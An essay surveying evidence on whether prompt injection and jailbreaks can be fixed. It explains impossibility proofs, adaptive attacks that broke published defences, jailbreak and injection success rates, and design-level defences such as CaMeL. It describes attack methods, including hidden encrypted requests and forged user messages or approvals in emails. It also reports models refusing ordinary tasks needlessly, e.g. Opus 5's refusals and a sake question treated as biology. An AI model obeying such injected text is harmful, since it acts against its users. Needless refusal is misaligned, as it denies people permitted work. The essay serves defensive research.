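The more thoroughly people have looked for a fix without finding one, the stronger the evidence that none exists. A small group of specialists studied ETH for 27 years without refuting it, and it was refuted in the same month that AI companies applied their models to it and related problems. Security researchers named prompt injection only in 2022.

Suppose a reader starts with even odds that an adequate fix exists, and thinks human researchers would have had a 30 percent chance of finding it by now if it did. Their failure multiplies the odds by 0.7, which leaves a 41 percent chance that a fix exists. Suppose AI companies then run a search that would find an existing fix 60 percent of the time, and it also fails. The odds fall to 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28, which is a 22 percent chance. A failed AI search could therefore be better evidence of impossibility than anything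 available today. Until someone runs that search, the reader's estimate should remain 41 percent, with the expectation that it will change.

In October 2026, Gasarch asked whether it is safe to assume that known techniques can't solve a problem if AI hasn't solved it within ten years. He thought probably not, because AI won't make every connection between fields and companies might stop looking. Fortnow has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but still believes that P versus NP needs techniques AI won't come up with on its own. A fix for prompt injection may come soon if it only requires a new combination of known ideas, but if it requires a different kind of model, somebody also has to pay to train one and test it.

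Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof. An attack on a language model is nearly as easy to check, which is how OpenAI's attacking model learned to trick the company's own browser agent. There is no such check for a defence inside the model, so AI-assisted research may help attackers faster than it helps the people trying to train the weakness away.

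Defenders have better prospects with protections outside the model. A rule that stops an agent from sending email after it has read a stranger's message is ordinary software, and AI can help write it, test it and sometimes prove that it works. Defenders can also run the same searches for attacks as criminals, as OpenAI does, and start before the product goes on sale. An expert who says that nobody has found a fix could usefully say which of these searches people have tried, and how much computing power they used to look for new designs rather than new filters.

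## Impossibility proofs for AI defences and what they leave open

The anonymous commenter who disputed Bruce Schneier's claim about prompt injection could point to what the cited paper proved. The standing of the people who cite a mathematical proof doesn't matter, because anyone who knows the mathematics can check whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Sometimes a computer can check this too.

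Deciding whether a proof's assumptions fit real systems still takes judgement. A theorem about "defences" applies only to what its definition of a defence covers, and several recent papers on AI security use definitions much narrower than their titles suggest.

### Filters that rewrite prompts

Some defences use a filter that rewrites a prompt before the model sees it, for example by removing suspicious phrases. Such a filter is continuous if it turns very similar prompts into very similar prompts. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no continuous filter can leave every safe prompt unchanged and also make every other prompt safe.

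Suppose each prompt is a number from 0 to 1, which is also its danger score, and only prompts below 0.5 count as safe. The filter must leave 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on unchanged. These numbers get arbitrarily close to 0.5, so a continuous filter must leave 0.5 unchanged too, since changing it would require a sudden jump. The filter therefore lets through a prompt that doesn't count as safe.

The general proof works the same way. The prompts that a continuous filter leaves unchanged form a closed set, which includes its own edge. The safe prompts form an open set, so their edge lies outside the set. If the space of prompts is in one piece and contains both safe and unsafe prompts, the safe region must have an edge, and the filter has to leave the prompts on that edge unchanged along with the safe ones. A computer has checked the proof, so there is little reason to doubt that the conclusion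 follows.

We can infer very little about serious harm from that conclusion. In the toy case, a filter could leave every number up to 0.5 unchanged and replace any larger number x with 1 − x. This filter is continuous. It turns 0.51 into 0.49, and it turns the most dangerous prompt, 1, into the safest, 0. It fails only on the prompt at exactly 0.5, and if the definition of "safe" included 0.5, it wouldn't fail. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the failure is harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is harmless.

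They also prove two stronger results under extra conditions. Suppose that the danger score changes by at most L per unit of distance between prompts, and that the filter never increases the distance between two prompts by more than a factor of K. If z is an edge prompt that the filter leaves unchanged, and τ is the safety threshold, then a prompt at distance δ from z still has a score of at least

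τ − LKδ

after filtering. In the toy case L and K can both be 1, so the filter can't bring 0.51 below 0.49. But 0.49 is safe.

The other result would matter more, because it leaves a whole region of prompts clearly unsafe. It requires that

G > ℓ(K + 1)

where G is how steeply danger rises at the edge, and ℓ is the most that danger changes per unit of distance along the paths on which the filter moves prompts. This can happen only if danger rises steeply in one direction while the filter pushes prompts in another, where danger hardly changes. The toy case has only one direction, so it can't meet the condition unless the filter does nothing.

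Bhatt and colleagues tested this result on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. They put prompts on a grid according to how indirect they were and how much they appealed to authority, and found 66 unsafe squares. In the main test, the defence left every prompt unchanged, so all 66 stayed unsafe. Another defence moved prompts almost sideways, at 89.5 degrees to the direction in which danger fell fastest. The theorem predicted that three squares would stay unsafe. Those three did, and 65 others were also unsafe afterwards. A filter that could move prompts by up to eight squares left none unsafe, but the theorem didn't apply to it because it wasn't continuous.

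The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that refuses prompts, for the same reason. In the toy case, the filter would jump from passing 0.499 to blocking 0.5, but it would leave every safe prompt unchanged and block every unsafe one. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 block requests instead of rewriting them, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Bhatt and colleagues also exempt better training, changes to the architecture and filters on the model's output.

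Text consists of separate tokens, so it isn't obvious what continuity means for real prompts. Bhatt and colleagues prove that, for a finite list of prompts, a filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all the others safe must turn two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a defect, because if the filter turns an attack into "Summarise this page", the model receives the same text as it would from someone who wanted a summary. The operator only has to log attacks before the filter removes them.

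### Filters that must recognise an attack

A filter that refuses dangerous prompts has to recognise them, which is trivial in the toy case because the danger score is the prompt itself. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no fast filter can recognise dangerous prompts.

Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but slow to solve. The setter multiplies two secret primes to get n and picks a starting number r. The answer is

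r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring r over and over, t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 6, the successive remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Somebody who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. For those primes, adding (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 to the exponent doesn't change the remainder, so 2^64 leaves the same remainder as 2^4, which is 16. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a fast way to find the shortcut without them.

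An attacker creates such a puzzle, uses its answer to encrypt a harmful request, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely next words. The attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted text, and because both look random, the prompt reads like any other. The target model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter with much less computing time can't solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

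An ordinary model wouldn't look for the hidden message. Ball and colleagues designed a theoretical target model that does, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that contrived attacks have become real before, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a system of contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw once regarded as theoretical. The theorem should be a greater concern for people who download models from developers they don't trust than for people worried about ordinary jailbreaks.

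The attack also has limits when the model is malicious. If a filter has as much computing time as the model, it can solve the puzzle too. If the hidden request is for instructions to build a bomb, the answer will contain those instructions in plain text, where an output filter can find them. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters, but it covers answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

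Their four main results on detecting harmful prompts or answers rest on different assumptions, none of which anyone has proved:

| What the filter can't reliably detect | Extra condition | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | The filter is much faster than the model | Secure time-lock puzzles of the kind above |
| Harmful prompts | The attacker and the model share a secret key | One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
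| Harmful prompts | The attacker knows the model's public key | Public-key encryption |
| Harmful answers | The harm is very hard to compute | Secure time-lock puzzles of the kind above |

One version of the secret-key result needs no assumption. If the key is as long as the hidden request, the attacker can use it once as a one-time pad, a form of encryption that no amount of computing can break.

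In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography. They didn't name any algorithms, so we can't tell from the announcement whether the time-lock assumption is affected. That assumption was already known to be vulnerable to a large quantum computer, which could find the secret primes and take the shortcut.

Cryptographers have designed other time-lock puzzles that might withstand quantum computers, based on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Ball and colleagues left open whether their proof would work with these puzzles. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a quantum attack on certain structured lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, the attack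 is far from practical against the current US standards, and Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. A future version of the proof would therefore rest on a safer assumption if it used unstructured lattices.

None of the four results assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October. All except the one-time-pad version do need P ≠ NP, because they rely on one-way functions, which can't exist if P = NP. Disproving one of the assumptions would remove this particular argument that no working filter exists, but wouldn't provide a working filter.

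### Instructions and data inside the model

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) is about the model itself rather than filters. Its mathematical argument is related to David C's point that an LLM has no firm boundary between instructions and data.

Pant and colleagues define a property called Semantic-Faithful Control, which a model has if its important decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool, depend only on what outside text means, not on how it is written. For example, a model with this property that refuses a request in English would also refuse it in Base64, a code that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They argue from three results that no defence inside the model can guarantee this property.

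One result concerns how well anyone could tell trusted text from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal activity. If the two are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

error = ½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if both kinds of text produce the same pattern of activity and 1 if their patterns never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the best method makes mistakes 5 percent of the time.

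The formula is standard, and TV must be below 1 for single words as they enter the model, because "write" has the same representation whoever typed it. But the model's decisions depend on later representations, which also reflect a word's position and surroundings. Pant and colleagues assume that instructions and user text overlap in these later representations, but don't prove it. They support the assumption by measuring how far apart 300 instruction texts and 300 user texts lay inside a small Llama model. That measure can't establish an overlap, because two groups of points can lie close together without sharing any. Ye and colleagues' experiment, in which changing the role tags made almost no difference, is better evidence that current models track the source of text poorly.

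The result about control is that untrusted text enters the calculation behind every important decision, because models use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different parts of their input. This is correct and unavoidable, since an agent has to take in an email to summarise it. But taking in the email doesn't mean the agent will obey it, just as a bank clerk who reads a forged cheque won't necessarily accept it.

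Pant and colleagues' remaining result is that good behaviour on training examples doesn't guarantee good behaviour on other wordings of the same request, because there are endless wordings and training can cover only a finite number. That is also correct, but it holds for anything people check by example. A million correct sums don't guarantee that a calculator will get the next one right, yet the calculator may never make a mistake, and an engineer may be able to prove that by examining its circuits.

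Together, the three results support the modest conclusion that training on examples can't by itself guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control. Pant and colleagues go further and call perfect control impossible. In the last step of their proof, they conclude that the property fails on some unseen wording because a defence can't guarantee the right decision there, which doesn't follow. A model that turns down every tool request is a counterexample. It would be useless for most purposes, but it satisfies the property perfectly for tool use.

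Semantic-Faithful Control also differs from resistance to prompt injection. An agent that obeys every command from a stranger, however it is worded, has the property but is completely insecure. The property is also missing from an agent that handles English well and refuses everything in Base64, even if no attack on it ever succeeds. So even a flawless proof about this property wouldn't show whether developers can prevent prompt injection.

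Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on two small models, and neither complied with any of them. The attacks changed the length and tone of the replies, but the researchers accept that this doesn't violate their property in the strict sense.

The theorem does not apply to architectures that enforce a separation, for instance by processing trusted and untrusted text in different parts of the model, or by letting ordinary software outside the model decide which tools it may use. It therefore doesn't cover an agent's use of its email tool if a program the model can't override controls that tool. The theorem is still a reasonable argument for changing the design instead of relying on more training, though David C had already made that argument without the mathematics.

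### Claims the agent can't check

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes a problem that separating instructions from data wouldn't solve. For example, an agent handling travel refunds might receive an email saying that the department head has approved a payment. Even if the agent correctly identifies the email as data from outside, it may not be able to tell whether the approval is real. If it ignores all such claims, it will also ignore the true ones.

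Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their argument on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a laboratory may send a test result to the patient's doctor but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from sharing information to taking actions. On their account, a prompt injection gives the agent false information about the context, such as a forged approval, that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

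Their proof takes two situations that look identical to the agent after it has made every check available to it. In one of them the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has faked the evidence. Since the agent can't tell them apart, it acts with the same probability, p, in both:

chance of carrying out the attack + chance of blocking the genuine request = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two error rates must therefore be 50 percent or more. An agent that pays 90 percent of such refunds will pay 90 percent of the fraudulent ones and refuse 10 percent of the genuine ones.

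The proof is short and sound, and it assumes nothing about how language models work, so it would also hold for a new architecture or a human assistant. That makes it harder to get around than the other theorems about AI, but it means the problem isn't peculiar to AI. Finance departments had the same problem long before computers existed, and a careful clerk would handle it by telephoning the department head.

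Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian agree that the theorem doesn't apply if a trustworthy check can distinguish the two situations. They haven't proved that every agent will face a pair to which the theorem applies, but they argue informally that many will, because attackers can invent endless false contexts and each kind of check covers only some of them. Their argument is plausible for an agent with broad duties, but much less so for one that only books meeting rooms.

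The two errors also rarely cost the same. Suppose that one refund email in 100 is fraudulent, that paying a fraudulent claim loses £500, and that refusing a genuine one wastes £20 of somebody's time. Paying every claim costs an average of £5 per email, and refusing every claim costs £19.80. If each fraud would lose £50,000, paying every claim would cost £500 per email, so the agent should refuse or ask a person. But an agent that always paid would soon attract more fraud, so the share might not stay at one in 100.

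In one experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a model repeatedly rewrite emails to get an assistant to send a message its user hadn't authorised. The model succeeded in 96.7 percent of 150 cases, most often by forging an earlier message from the user and quoting it in the email. The assistant could have avoided this by accepting permission only from the user directly, but then it would also have ignored genuine permissions quoted in emails.

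In another experiment, a colleague's email combined a request the assistant was allowed to carry out with one it wasn't. Of the three models tested, the worst carried out the forbidden request in 65 percent of cases. When the user had said explicitly that messages to outsiders needed approval, that model's rate fell to 12 percent and the other two never carried out the forbidden request. All three still did most of the work they were allowed to do. Many failures of current agents are therefore avoidable, even if the theorem means some are unavoidable.

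### Viruses and crashed computers

Engineers have worked with impossibility theorems for decades. In 1984 Fred Cohen showed that no program can always decide correctly whether another program is a virus, which he defined as a program that can infect others by copying itself into them. If a perfect detector existed, somebody could write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the detector calls it harmless, and does nothing if the detector calls it a virus. The detector would be wrong whichever answer it gave.

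Cohen's proof assumes a detector that must classify every program without error. Security engineers gave up that requirement. Antivirus software misses some viruses and sometimes blocks harmless programs, but people still find it useful. A phone that runs only software its maker has approved doesn't need to recognise viruses, though it also shuts out many harmless programs. Cohen also pointed out that limiting how programs and users share information would limit how far a virus could spread.

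Malicious software has still done enormous damage. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. It spread because many organisations hadn't installed an update, released two months earlier, that fixed the Windows flaw it exploited, not because it was undetectable in Cohen's sense.

In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson published an equally discouraging theorem about groups of computers that must agree on something, such as whether a payment went through. They assumed that every message arrives eventually but may take any length of time, and that one computer may crash. They proved that no procedure without random choices can guarantee that the working computers will agree. The difficulty is that the working computers can't tell a crashed computer from a slow one.

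The proof starts with a position in which every computer votes no, so the outcome must be no. It then changes the votes to yes one at a time, until every computer votes yes and the outcome must be yes. If each of these starting positions had a fixed outcome, changing a single computer's vote would at some point flip the outcome. But if that computer crashes before sending anything, the others receive the same messages whichever way it would have voted, so they can't reach different outcomes. At least one starting position must therefore leave the outcome open, and Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that unlucky delays can keep it open forever.

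Engineers responded by choosing which failure to tolerate. Paxos, a procedure designed by Leslie Lamport, prevents computers from settling on different answers, but in theory it can stall forever. In practice most messages arrive promptly, so long stalls are rare, and large cloud services rely on Paxos and similar procedures. Other procedures use random choices and reach agreement with probability 1.

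The agreement theorem is a less worrying comparison for prompt injection than Cohen's theorem, but Cohen's is the closer match. Long network delays are mostly accidents, while virus writers and prompt injection attackers both deliberately look for the cases a defence gets wrong. The best remedy for viruses, allowing only approved software, is harder to apply to prompt injection. A phone with that restriction is still very useful, but an agent that reads only approved text can't answer email from strangers or search the open web.

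### Which reading each proof supports

None of these theorems includes a date or measures how much harm will follow, so none supports the dated or the acceptable-risk reading of "unfixable".

| Theorem | Reading it supports | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues on rewriting filters | Perfect-defence, but only for continuous filters that leave safe prompts unchanged | Refusing prompts, filtering output, better training, new architectures |
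| Ball and colleagues on recognising attacks | Perfect-defence, for filters outside certain specially built models, mostly under cryptographic assumptions | Models without the hidden mechanism, filters as powerful as the model, output filters where harm is easy to recognise |
| Pant and colleagues on instructions and data | Architecture, but only as far as showing that training on examples can't provide a guarantee | Enforced separation, outside control of tools, proofs about a particular model |
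| Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian on claims the agent can't check | Perfect-defence, for any architecture, wherever a true claim and a false one look identical | Trustworthy checks, asking the user, narrower duties |
| Cohen on viruses | Perfect-defence, for detectors that must never make a mistake | Tolerating some errors, running only approved software, limiting sharing |
| Fischer, Lynch and Paterson on agreement | Perfect-defence, for procedures without random choices when delays have no limit | Random choices, limits on delays, tolerating rare stalls |

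## What tests of real defences show

The theorems do not rule out defences that usually work, and only experiments can show whether any do. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. For most of them, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Three of the defences add wording to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the outside text. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are detectors, separate classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. Two run a hidden check that a hijacked model should fail.

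Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker: a program that adjusts an attack using the model's internal calculations, a language model that learns to attack through trial and reward, an automated search that keeps the best attempts and varies them, and more than 500 people in an online contest. They did not tightly limit computing power, and in the tests of detectors the search had access to the detector's confidence score.

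| Type of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ and Circuit Breakers, 100%; Meta-SecAlign, 96% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, above 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON, 95%; Data Sentinel, every case |

Fixed sets of known attacks had succeeded far less often, getting past Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1 percent of the time and past Meta-SecAlign 2 percent of the time. On a selection of cases that both the automated search and the human contestants attempted, the search succeeded in 69 percent, while at least one contestant succeeded in every case.

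### Why attackers should know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence, using knowledge of that defence. A test that uses only old attacks can mislead, because a developer can train a model to resist all of them, while real attackers who fail will try something else. Security engineers have therefore long followed a principle set out by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Secrecy did protect MELON a little, as the search beat it 76 percent of the time without details of how it worked and 95 percent of the time with full details.

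One successful attack refutes a defence, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough. Nasr and colleagues therefore write that the best result a defence can get from a test is not being proved broken.

Twelve broken defences don't show that every defence will break. If 22 percent of all existing designs worked, a random sample of 12 would still contain only failures about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The 12 weren't a random sample either. All of them depend on a language model or a classifier detecting that something is wrong, so their failures are correlated, much like the errors of experts who have read the same papers. None of them sets in advance what a deceived agent is allowed to do. Five of the paper's authors had already helped to design CaMeL, a defence that does.

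### Minutes, hours and dollars

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken and chose not to consider how much work it took. The UK AI Security Institute measures that work in time, and the rise from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies reported comes from its measurements.

In the same talk, Davies said that progress was uneven. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for requests about biological weapons and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The latest models from different developers took from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies credited the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break in a contest the institute ran with the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers had also improved, and Davies thought defenders were still a long way from solving the problem.

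Needing seven hours of expert work to find a jailbreak would stop most casual users but not an organised group, and a group that finds a reliable jailbreak can pass it on to people who couldn't have found it themselves.

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared developers directly in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assembled 1,500 attacks from 67 mostly public techniques, choosing 1,000 at random and 500 on the advice of an experienced tester. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

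| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The last column assumes an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so it is more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, since the testers found no jailbreaks to price. They also left out adaptive attacks, which cost too much to run on this scale. This was an easy test by the standard of *The Attacker Moves Second*, so failing it is stronger evidence that a model is weak than passing it is that a model is secure. The automated scoring missed about 24 percent of real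 jailbreaks in a check against human judgements, so the true counts may be higher.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), concludes that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology". This fairly describes the gap between Grok and Claude, because the weaker developers could copy defences that their competitors already use. At least one seems to have caught up. The security company F5 (2026) put Grok 4.5 at the bottom of its own ranking in August, but a later model, Grok 4.7, reached third place in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, less than five points behind the leader.

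The strongest models can still be broken, but it takes a determined expert weeks, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave estimates, according to the podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* from The Cognitive Revolution. Gleave had worked on this kind of problem for a decade, mostly convinced that it was unsolvable. He now thinks defenders have the advantage in one area, stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over a long conversation. The attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor detecting it.

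Gleave's change of mind is stronger evidence than another signature on a statement, because Gleave had publicly argued for the earlier position. It applies less well to prompt injection, where an attacker may need only one wrong action. It also doesn't cover models that anyone can download, which FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break. Strong safeguards can also affect harmless requests. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated the question as biology and handed it to a weaker model.

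### Success rates for prompt injection

Anthropic publishes prompt-injection results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat covers the results for Claude Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) covers those for Fable 5, and The Decoder covers those for Opus 5.

| Model | Setting | What the attacker was allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a computer through its screen | One attempt, extra safeguards off | 17.8% |
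| Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 attempts, extra safeguards off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 attempts, extra safeguards on | 57.1% |
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding | Adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's general test | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browsing | 129 scenarios | 0% |

The rates in the last column come from different settings, so they don't show that the risk fell from 57 percent to zero in five months. Opus 4.6 itself scored zero over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. On Gray Swan's test, the rate fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. On the coding test, it fell from 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8 to 0.41 percent for Fable 5. Those are large improvements. The zero for browsing is less precise than it looks. If the 129 scenarios were independent,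 a true rate of 2.3 percent would still produce no successes one time in 20.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the injected text arrived directly in the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, which is how a stranger would normally reach an agent.

### Training against stronger attacks

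Meta-SecAlign, one of the 12 broken defences, trains a model on pairs of responses to a document containing an injected command. The good response does what the user asked, and the bad one obeys the injection. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found two faults in this method and corrected both.

One fault was that the training attacks were weak. Chen and colleagues had another language model improve each one over 240 attempts before training on it. The other fault was in the mathematics. To keep a model useful, this kind of training stops it from drifting too far from the original model, but Meta-SecAlign made the comparison on documents that contained an injection, where the original behaves badly. SecPO compares the new model with the original's behaviour on the clean document:

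loss = −log σ(β log [π(good | injected) / π₀(good | clean)] − β log [π(bad | injected) / π₀(bad | clean)])

Here π is the probability the model in training gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability the original model gives to it. The number β sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the original, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good response becomes more likely and the bad one less likely. Meta-SecAlign's formula is the same except that it has "injected" where SecPO's has "clean".

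Chen and colleagues then ran the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that use tools such as email. The attacker had up to 800 attempts at each case. It succeeded in 81.3 percent of cases against the undefended model, 78.8 percent against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8 percent against SecPO. Successful attacks also became more expensive, averaging $34.90 each instead of $5.92. The model did about as well as before on ordinary tasks.

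This is the best evidence so far against the idea that training can't help much while instructions and data share one stream of text. Chen and colleagues write that it weakens the claim that "you cannot rely on a model to be secure". But the 8.8 percent rate comes from only seven of 80 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 4 and 17 percent. Also, $35 is very little to a criminal who expects to steal thousands.

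The method's designers also acknowledge its limits. It assumes that somebody has correctly labelled which text to trust, and it doesn't address jailbreaks. They trained and tested the larger model with its reasoning mode switched off. Their main tests assume that the attacker can't see the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), although the designers have published those weights. They argue that attacks found using the weights tend to be gibberish that a simple filter can catch. Stronger attacks may appear, and many of the successful ones already resembled social engineering. In a larger benchmark, the agent still finished the user's task in 75 of the 140 cases where the attack worked, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

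Google and OpenAI reported further progress in October 2026, when they announced Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.1 Terra. Chen and colleagues still don't think prompt injection is solved, partly because some secure models refuse too much. In one test, Opus 5 completed 70.0 percent of ordinary tasks that required an agent to change its plans, compared with 83.3 percent for GPT-5.5 and 71.7 percent for the much smaller model that Chen and colleagues had started from. Their inspection suggested that needless refusals explained much of Opus 5's low score.

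### A hundred attempts

Anthropic tested an earlier version of its browser agent against an adaptive attacker that combined many known techniques, and the attacks succeeded about 1 percent of the time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem. A low success rate still matters because attackers can try again, and repeating an attack by email costs almost nothing. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success reaches about 50 percent after 69 attempts and 63 percent after 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634). Cutting the success rate to 0.1 percent lowers the figure for 100 attempts to about 10 percent, but it returns to about 63 percent after 1,000 attempts.

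Real attempts aren't independent. If they were, at 17.8 percent per attempt, at least one of 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 would have been practically certain to succeed, but the measured success rate over 200 attempts was 78.6 percent. Some scenarios are easy to attack and others are very hard, and repeating an attack in a hard one doesn't help much. In the extreme case, a 1 percent success rate could mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99, so 100 attempts at a single randomly chosen scenario would still have only a 1 percent chance of success. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than independent attempts would.

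Published rates are therefore hard to compare without the number of attempts. Opus 5's rate was 2.0 percent after 15 attempts. If each attempt was independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in 800 attempts would be 66 percent. If the successes came from a few scenarios that are always vulnerable, the rate would stay at 2 percent. A buyer who sees only "2 percent" can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

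On the acceptable-risk reading of "unfixable", the cost of each successful attack matters as much as its probability. Suppose a hospital's agent receives 1,000 emails a year containing injected instructions and obeys 1 percent of them, or about ten. If the worst it can do is put a message in the wrong folder, at £20 a time, the expected loss is £200 a year, which most hospitals would accept. If each success leaks patient records and costs £500,000, the expected loss is £5 million a year. To reduce that to £200 by making the model more resistant, the developer would have to lower the success rate to one in 2.5 million. Nobody could confirm such a rate with a few hundred test scenarios, because 95 percent confidence would require about 7.5 million independent attempts without a success.

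A hospital that wants an acceptable risk will usually do better to limit what a deceived agent can do. It can check those limits by reading the rules and the software that enforces them, instead of estimating a tiny probability.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

The simplest design of this kind uses two language models. The first chooses the agent's actions but never sees outside text, while the second reads the outside text but has no tools. The agent can show the second model's results to the user without the first model seeing them. An agent built this way can safely summarise an email from a stranger, because nothing in the email can influence which actions the agent takes.

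*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) develops the idea further with a system called CaMeL. The model in charge turns the user's request into a short program before anything reads the outside text. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks that data against a set of rules before every action. A rule might forbid sending a file to an address that appeared in a stranger's email. If the software and the rules are correct, an injected command can't add a step to the program or send data anywhere the rules forbid, however it is worded.

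The guarantee makes CaMeL somewhat less useful. It completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. It handles requests such as "do whatever my manager's email asks" poorly, because the steps depend on text that the planning model isn't given. Somebody also has to write the rules, and a user who must approve every exception may soon approve them without looking. The guarantee covers actions and the movement of data but not the accuracy of what the system writes, so a malicious email can still cause the system to summarise it falsely.

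Some tasks are impossible if the model in charge gets no information from outside text. An agent can't fix a reported bug, for example, without details from the report. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a separate model reads the outside text and can pass on only a few kinds of information that can't contain a command: whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers, and choices from a list written in advance by the designer. For a bug, it might pass on the file, the line number and the type of fault. The system also limits how many values this model can send at once, because a long enough list of numbers could spell out a sentence.

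Jacob and colleagues built a shopping agent, a calendar agent and a bug-fixing agent this way. Prompt injections against all three failed every time, and they report that the agents remained useful. The design works with any language model, so a company doesn't have to train its own. But the designer has to know in advance which facts the agent will need, and the design rules out tasks where the model in charge has to follow an argument or written instructions from outside.

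An attacker can still influence the values. In the shopping agent, the reader gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. A malicious review could get the reader to report a 10, and the agent might then buy the wrong kettle. Jacob and colleagues treat misleading information as a separate problem from prompt injection because it doesn't change the agent's task. A forged approval would cause the same problem if the reader only had to say whether the department head had agreed.

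Chen and colleagues add that sandboxes, which are supposed to confine a program, have failed even when people believed they were guaranteed to be secure. The software that enforces an agent's limits can also have bugs, but programmers can usually fix them once somebody finds them.

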